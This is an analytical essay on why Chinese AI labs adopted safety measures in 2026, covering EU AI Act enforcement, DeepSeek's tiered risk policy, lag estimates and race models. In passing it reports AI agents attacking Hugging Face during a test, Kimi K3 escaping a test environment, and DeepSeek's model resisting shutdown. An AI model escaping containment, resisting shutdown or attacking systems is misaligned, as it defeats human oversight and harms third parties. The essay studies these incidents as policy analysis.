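None of the Chinese rules in force required a lab to filter out hacking material, delay releasing model weights or publish a risk policy. From 16 October, the interim registration applied to some exports, but a company could comply without adding any safeguard.

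The recent attack on Hugging Face and GLM-5.3's hacking ability explain Z.ai's review well. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack a month earlier, and Z.ai knew from its own tests that GLM-5.3 was much better than its predecessor at turning flaws into working attacks. Foreign customers may have mattered too. The Straits Times notes that Z.ai sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon Web Services, and an American provider would not want to be the source of the next attack.

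In the months before October, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did badly in British and American government tests, the model escaped from a test environment, and Moonshot's agents gave dangerous answers. The government tests make it hard to separate the effect of these incidents from the effect of foreign government pressure. The testers had no power over Moonshot, but their report gave foreign officials and customers a reason to worry about its next model.

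Tencent probably began filtering Hy4's data before its own agents embarrassed it in October. It was more likely influenced by the attack on Hugging Face and by the views of its chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, on what models would soon be able to do. Tencent also depends on the goodwill of Chinese regulators for its games and messaging businesses, so it has more reason than most labs to act on a hint from them.

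DeepSeek's policy does not look like a response to the export draft. The draft sorts models mainly by size, training computation and ranking, while DeepSeek sorts them by what they can do in each area of risk. DeepSeek's policy also covers biology and manipulation, which are not the subject of the draft's ban on attack tools. The policy does not resemble the September framework either, because the framework grades risks partly by where people use a system and how widely it has spread. The Bulgarian news site Actualno calls the policy a direct result of a change of attitude in China, which it attributes to more autonomous models and to the September framework. More autonomous models are a plausible cause, but the site gives no evidence that DeepSeek was following the framework.

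### Pressure from Brussels

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever it is based. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer has to evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* lists large-scale harm and misuse in cyber, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear contexts among these risks. An open licence does not exempt such a model, according to Arab48. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

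The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese models used about twice that. They are therefore subject to the European duties, though they fall below the computing threshold in Beijing's draft. For models offered in Europe, EU law required tests for dangerous capabilities before any Chinese law did.

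Its penalties are moderate, with a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). For a start-up with little revenue the limit would be €15 million, which a company as valuable as DeepSeek could easily pay. Losing European customers would be worse. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

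A recall could end a hosted service in Europe but not the use of downloaded weights, so the Commission has less influence over a Chinese lab that earns nothing from European downloads than over one that sells API access there. That influence should grow as labs depend more on foreign API sales.

The European Commission has already started requesting information from AI developers about their safety practices. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) first reported the requests in the last week of August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

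Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in an interview published on 9 October that several Chinese companies had received a request, Rhein-Zeitung reports. The Commission has not named them. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Virkkunen did not say which questions the Chinese companies got. A list of the ten most advanced developers would probably include at least one Chinese lab, but the Chinese recipients could all have been in the copyright group. As Arab48 points out, a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

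The safety questions concerned security, independent outside evaluation and post-release monitoring, according to Mondaq. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation. A Chinese lab that received these documents in August would have had a good reason to hire an evaluator that autumn. DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai all worked with evaluators in the following months. Customers and incidents could explain this equally well, and nobody outside the Commission and the companies seems to know whether any of the three received the safety questions.

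No leading Chinese lab appears to have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

The Commission's attention has since turned mainly to American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, reported at the top that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. If European pressure explains what Chinese labs did that autumn, they acted mostly because they expected enforcement.

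### Pressure from Washington and elsewhere

Other governments have mostly pressed Chinese labs about issues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot settle. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that had blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from official devices by early 2025. In the United States, NASA and the Navy told their staff not to use it, and like the other governments, they were concerned about what DeepSeek did with people's data.

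These bans could encourage a lab to look trustworthy in general, but they do not explain the particular safeguards of 2026 well. They came more than a year earlier, and DeepSeek did not respond to them by publishing a risk policy. American chip controls are also a poor explanation, because the US government has not offered to relax them for labs that test more. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese industry worries about potential American sanctions, and this fear might give a lab more reason to prevent a cyberattack that investigators could trace to its model.

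Diplomacy has so far put less pressure on individual labs. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. The announcement gave Chinese labs no new duties, and no later round seems to have added any. The incident channel could eventually matter, since Beijing would need to hear about accidents from its labs before reporting them to Washington. But Moonshot and Tencent launched their filtered models within six weeks of the announcement, too soon for the dialogue to be a likely cause.

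### DeepSeek's wording and the European code

DeepSeek's policy offers a better clue than the dates, because parts of it closely resemble the safety chapter of the EU code.

| Subject | EU code (July 2025) | DeepSeek's policy (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General term | Systemic risk | Systemic risk, treated as another name for frontier risk |
| Areas of risk | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
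| Meaning of loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | People can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model |
| Meaning of manipulation | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, by means such as persuasion and deception | Manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale, by means such as persuasion and deception |
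| Where risk comes from | A model's capabilities, its propensities, and what its tools and setting allow it to do | A model's capabilities, its inclinations, the resources it can use and its setting |
| Safety margin | Part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable | A condition for publishing the weights of the most capable models |

DeepSeek's definitions come from Liu's account, and its explanation of the term comes from a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Two developers worried about the same dangers could easily choose the same four areas, but they would be less likely to independently define loss of control with the same three verbs, or manipulation with the same pairs of nouns.

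DeepSeek's use of the word "systemic" also suggests European influence. DeepSeek says people call these dangers either systemic risks or frontier risks, and it chose the term in the European law. The Chinese framework from which it took its red-line categories has "frontier" in its title, as do the documents of several American labs. "Systemic risk" is a common phrase in Chinese too, but mostly in financial regulation.

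DeepSeek also promised to protect its weights from theft and to monitor public reports and research about its models after release, Zhidongxi reports. Together with Concordia's evaluation, these promises cover the main subjects of the Commission's safety questions. DeepSeek also published a summary of its policy, and the code asks signatories to publish a summary of their safety framework where this helps to manage the risks.

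DeepSeek's policy resembles the code but leaves out radiological and nuclear risks. Both documents allow a developer to compare its model with another company's, but the code generally expects the comparison model to be one whose risks are already acceptable. A model qualifies for DeepSeek's lowest level as long as a stronger open model exists, however dangerous the stronger model may be. If DeepSeek had written its policy purely to satisfy the Commission, it would probably have avoided this difference.

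The wording could also have reached DeepSeek indirectly. Concordia called its November report a "systemic risk assessment" and covered nearly the same areas of risk. DeepSeek may have borrowed from Concordia, which follows foreign regulation closely, or Concordia may have used the terms its client wanted. Another possible source is OpenAI's framework for California and Europe.

A company can also copy a foreign text without feeling bound by it. DeepSeek might have used the European code because it was the most detailed text available. ChinaTalk points out that China's export draft uses the same figure, 10²⁶ operations, as a 2023 American executive order and California's AI law. The commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice, and it was plainly not trying to comply with Californian law.

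Judging from the policy's wording and timing, DeepSeek most likely drew on the European code, directly or through Concordia, and the Act's enforcement was most likely one reason it published the policy when it did. The first conclusion is fairly safe, but the second is much less certain. A letter from the Commission to DeepSeek dated August 2026 would settle most of the second question.

### What would count as a case without pressure

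No measure from August to December 2026 is a clear case of a lab acting without government pressure. In a clear case, a lab would adopt a costly safeguard against a risk that no government with power over its sales had told it to address or seemed likely to. The AI Act covers all the main risks and applies to open models, so any lab that offered a leading model in Europe had a possible legal reason for any safeguard it adopted.

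Z.ai's review in August comes closest to a safeguard adopted without government pressure. It preceded the main Chinese measures, followed an accident that alarmed the whole industry, and responded to something Z.ai had found in its own model. No known Chinese or European rule specifically required the company to delay releasing the weights while it warned software projects about their flaws. But the European Commission's powers had taken effect 12 days earlier, and a delay of about two weeks was a small burden for Z.ai.

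DeepSeek may also have acted without government pressure when it promised not to revise or block Concordia's report. European pressure may explain why there was a report, but it is a weaker explanation for why DeepSeek let Concordia publish that DeepSeek's model resisted shutdown.

If DeepSeek tested for frontier risks before the European duties began in August 2025, foreign law would be a weaker explanation for that testing, though DeepSeek could have anticipated the law. DeepSeek reportedly completed an unpublished evaluation that year, which might be an example if the work began before August.

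The final version of the export catalogue may be a better test of the Chinese government's influence. If the commerce ministry drops the draft's restrictions on cyber tools and Moonshot and Tencent still filter hacking material out of their next models, the draft was probably not their main reason for filtering. If they put the material back, it probably was. Outsiders can check by running the same cyber tests on each new model, as long as both companies keep publishing weights.

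## How a lag of several months changes the incentive

Chinese labs are some months behind the best American models. Being behind could make a lab careless about safety, because it has to hurry, or complacent, because someone else has already released something stronger. But it could also make safety work easier, since the lab can see which tests others ran and what went wrong. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the length of the lag, and published estimates range from about three months to eight or nine.

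### Estimates of the lag

A model's lag in months is the time between its release and that of the first leading model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this measure to a general index and put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as GPT-5.4 from March. The best closed model by then scored 60, so Z.ai would not have caught the leader in another 3.4 months unless the leader had stopped improving.

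Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months. These figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, though most of the strongest open models in 2026 were Chinese.

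Labs differ widely around the average lag. GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, scored 149.9 on Epoch's scale, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later and scored 151.6. That put it ahead of GPT-5 but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025, so its lag was between five and eight months. A difference of two points can change a lab's lag by months because the frontier advances in jumps, and Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159.

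Government testers found similar or longer lags. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The newest estimate is ChinaTalk's, from autumn 2026. It starts from Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and adds two months because American labs often wait a while before releasing their best models.

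| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, general ability | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and the frontier, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
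| ChinaTalk, autumn 2026 | Chinese and American models, by public release | About 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, autumn 2026 | The same, allowing for unreleased American models | About 9 months |

American labs presumably spend part of the two extra months on safety testing, though they also have other reasons to hold a model back, such as using it for their own research. According to ChinaTalk, there is evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out. If a Chinese lab also held its models for two months, its public lag would grow from seven months to nine, even though its engineers had fallen no further behind.

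### Why the lag differs by skill

The lag is longer for long tasks than for short ones. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. On AISI's long simulated network attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but in the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model of its time. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. It also treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

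Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on another model's answers, copies some skills more easily than others. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs have gained most from it in agentic coding, where they are also closest to the American labs. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, but a customer can still see which files an agent edits and which commands it runs. A lab can collect these actions, run tests to check that the code works, and train on the successful examples.

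A lab can't easily copy work that the American models refuse to do for it. This may be one reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse in July than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder also suggested that distillation might explain the gap. If so, the American labs' safeguards against misuse also slowed the spread of dangerous skills to competitors. The effect was brief, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 improved sharply at the same kind of work a month later, after more training of its own.

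The lag varies by skill. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of whether a model can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

No comparable figure seems to exist for biology, which is the most worrying gap in these measurements. AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities. Concordia AI did not say how many months V4 Pro trailed in biology, but found that the model might help users troubleshoot laboratory work. A model can therefore trail the frontier and still be capable enough to need safeguards.

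### What race models predict

The best-known formal model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

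A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes its expected payoff also just below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It will hold back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which is true when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to cut its own safety and overtake.

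With *e* at 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.2 when the gap is 0.1, and 0.6 when the gap is 0.3. The second team settles at 0.1 and 0.3, respectively. A wider gap makes both teams more careful, but the second team remains less careful than the first. This is why Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race becomes more dangerous with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about their own and each other's capabilities.

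Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revised that last conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, teams that discover they are far apart compete less aggressively, while teams that discover they are close take more risks. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. On this account, Chinese labs may take more risks if they believe Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag rather than CAISI's estimate of eight, because a shorter lag makes overtaking look more realistic.

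These models fit the Chinese labs only loosely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race ends with one winner, whereas real labs release new models several times a year and the second-best can still sell. The original model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but an open AI model from a fifth-place lab can cause one too if it is good enough at biology. The second team also can't copy the leader, though copying is mostly how Chinese labs have kept up.

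One lesson that does carry over is that a team cuts corners when doing so might change who wins. A Chinese lab that skips six weeks of testing will still be behind OpenAI, because every estimate of the lag is much longer than that. But skipping those weeks can easily put it ahead of other Chinese labs.

### An illustration: six more weeks of testing

Suppose a Chinese lab is four months behind and adds six weeks of safety testing to every major release, while the American labs keep their pace. These numbers are invented. How much the testing sets the lab back depends mostly on what the rest of the lab does during those six weeks.

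| How the lab arranges the tests | Lag at the first release | Lag at the fourth release |
|---|---|---|
| No added tests | 4 months | 4 months |
| After training, while the next model's training starts on time | About 5½ months | About 5½ months |
| After training, and the next model has to wait | About 5½ months | About 9½ months |
| Five weeks during training and one week at the end | Just over 4 months | Just over 4 months |

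In the second row, each model comes out six weeks late, but the delay doesn't accumulate because the engineers are already working on the next model. In the third row, the tests use chips or people that the next model needs, so each release adds six weeks to the delay, and after four releases the lab has lost 24 weeks. A lab short of chips has reason to worry about this case. In practice the lag would probably grow more slowly, because a lab that is further behind has more to copy.

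The approach in the fourth row adds almost no delay. The lab tests saved copies of the model during training, then needs only one more week to check the finished version, though it still has to pay for the chips that run the tests. That final week is essential because dangerous abilities can appear late in training, as GLM-5.3's hacking ability did.

A lab that publishes weights can also sell access immediately, behind its service-level filters, and use the six weeks to test the unfiltered model that downloaders would get. Its paying customers would notice no delay. Z.ai did a short version of this in August, when it offered GLM-5.3 about two weeks before publishing the weights.

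Anthropic has postponed its next training run, also for at least six weeks. This is closest to the third row because the next model has to wait. But the company has continued its smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Even a deliberate six-week delay may therefore slow progress by less than six weeks.

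### Too far behind to spare the time?

Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January 2026, people from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and described a sector too short of resources to match its American rivals. An executive who believes this could conclude that every week counts, or equally that the race for first place is lost and six weeks won't change that.

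Competition between the Chinese labs explains the hurry better. GLM-5.1 was probably the best Chinese model on Epoch's index for less than two weeks in April 2026 before Kimi K2.6 passed it. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max on the same day as Kimi K2.6, and it also scored higher than GLM-5.1, though lower than Kimi K2.6. If Z.ai had spent six more weeks testing GLM-5.1, two domestic competitors would have beaten the model before its release.

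Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025, and by mid-July 2026 the stock market valued it at $65 billion, according to CAISI. A valuation more than 600 times revenue depends on what investors expect from future models, so the company and its shareholders have a lot to lose if it seems to be falling behind.

This pressure would largely disappear if every Chinese lab tested for the same six weeks, because their order would stay the same. They would all fall slightly further behind the American labs, but they were not close to overtaking them anyway. OpenAI has made a similar argument in the US. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common industry standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. Chinese labs have no known agreement of this kind on testing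 time. They might be able to reach one without a government, but a regulator could impose it much more easily than seven competitors could negotiate it.

### Learning from the labs in front

A lab that trails by six months gets about six months' warning of what its own models will be able to do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, every Chinese lab learned that agents of that ability can attack real systems during a test, before most of them had such agents. They also learned which of OpenAI's precautions had failed, without going through the pauses, lawsuits and embarrassment that OpenAI did.

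Being behind should therefore make testing cheaper and better targeted. A trailing lab can read which dangers the leaders found in models of a given strength and look for those first. But Chinese labs had this information throughout 2025 and published almost no test results, so having it is not enough to make a lab use it.

However, some of the leaders' solutions don't work for a lab that publishes its models' weights, because it can't restrict a model to customers it has checked. It needs safeguards that remain in the weights, which the American labs have had less reason to develop.

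### Less new danger, or danger with fewer controls

Labs and their defenders often argue that a trailing model adds little danger because people can already get its abilities elsewhere. This is a good argument when the stronger model is also open.

The existence of stronger models is a poor argument that a release adds little risk when those models are all closed. The first open model to reach the same ability can be used without the controls that closed developers impose, even if it is only the tenth-best model in the world. The misuse risk from a release depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can already get without supervision, and the best open model adds the most.

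AISI measures the lag partly because it gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model to match it by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. By August, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at developing attacks in Anthropic's tests, so defenders had about four months to prepare.

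Attentive owners can repair a great deal of software during a four-month lag. Preparing for biological threats takes far longer, because it means stockpiling drugs, building detection systems and developing vaccines. An open lab would therefore need strong safeguards well before its models caught up with those of closed competitors in biology.

The lag gives the public some protection when a closed model comes first, but it does not reduce the trailing lab's responsibility by much. The lab probably feels less responsible, though, because it can easily and truthfully say that others are ahead.

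### What DeepSeek's levels mean for a lab that trails

DeepSeek has turned this comparison into a rule. Its strictest level, L3, applies only to models that match the frontier in an area of risk. L1 covers models weaker than the best open model, and L2 covers those in between.

A lab that stays a few months behind the best closed models never reaches L3, however dangerous its own models become, because those closed models keep improving too. If DeepSeek trails by seven months in December 2027, its new model will be about as capable as the best American model of May 2027. It might be able to help a beginner make a pathogen and would still be at L2 or below.

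L2 takes some work, since it involves the red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval, but a trailing model can avoid L2 as well. The August V4 Pro would probably have been at L1 in all five areas that Concordia tested, and a DeepSeek model slightly worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking could be at L1 for cyberattacks.

Others besides DeepSeek use relative thresholds. The EU's definition of systemic risk concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. The Act also has a threshold based on training computation, which does not change when competitors improve. A sample safety framework published by METR (2025) requires strong protection against theft of the weights only for models at least as capable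 as some open model. This makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

METR's sample rule works because it compares the model with something an attacker can already get. DeepSeek's L1 has the same justification, but its L3 does not, because the frontier set includes closed models that attackers cannot freely get. A fixed test of what the model can do would be a better trigger for the strictest level, although such tests are hard to design, especially in biology.

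### If American labs slow down

A slowdown in the United States would bring DeepSeek closer to L3. Suppose DeepSeek is seven months behind and keeps its pace. If every American lab halted for six weeks, the gap would shrink by about a fifth. A seven-month halt would close it, and DeepSeek's next model would face the strictest test.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs depend on American progress. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. This advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation. With fewer new American models to learn from, Chinese labs would slow down too.

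The effect would also depend on how the American labs slowed down. If they trained less, they would lose part of their real lead. If they kept training but released their models later, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and ChinaTalk expects the real gap to hold or even widen. But DeepSeek can compare its models only with those it can test or read about. If it left unreleased American models out of its frontier set, delayed American releases could temporarily push its own models up to L3, even though the true frontier was still far ahead. The rule would then be stricter than intended, which is better than being too lenient.

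A Chinese lab near the frontier could no longer say that others had already released something stronger, and it would have fewer accidents at other labs to learn from. It would also have a realistic chance of first place, which is when labs in the race models cut the most corners. DeepSeek would therefore be most tempted to ignore or rewrite its own rule just when the rule became strictest. Rewriting it would be easy for a company that reviews its policy every year.

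People who study the question disagree about whether an American slowdown would let Chinese labs catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that the United States has room to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China will probably be necessary. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

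If Lifland is right, Chinese labs would reach the frontier during any slowdown long enough to matter, and their safeguards would then be as important as those of American labs. If Parrack is right, Chinese labs would stay behind for longer, and the main danger from them would still be open models that can do what closed models could do months earlier. A short slowdown, such as Anthropic's six weeks, would change little in either case.

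### Did the cyber restrictions come because the gap was closing?

Between August and November 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent restricted their models' hacking abilities, which seems to support the idea that labs add safeguards as they catch up. AISI had found that the lag on cyber tasks was shrinking. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of the model that came closest to the American frontier in hacking, and Moonshot said it did not want its published weights to extend that frontier. There is no similar evidence of a closing gap in biology, where the labs announced fewer safeguards.

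But Moonshot seems to have begun filtering its training data before catching up, since Kimi K3 was still well below the newest American models in cyber ability when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. No known outside test places Tencent's Hy4 near the frontier either. If these labs had been waiting to catch up, they would have had no reason to act yet.

A simpler explanation is that the models had become good enough at hacking to cause serious trouble, regardless of how capable American models were by then. The lag on cyber tasks shrank by only two or three months in a year, while GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of developing attacks. A lab worried about what its model can do to other people's software will care much more about that increase in ability than about the smaller lag.

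The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens if American models leap ahead again in 2027. Labs that were responding to the gap could relax their restrictions and say they were no longer near the frontier, while labs that were responding to the danger would keep theirs, because their own models would be no safer than before.
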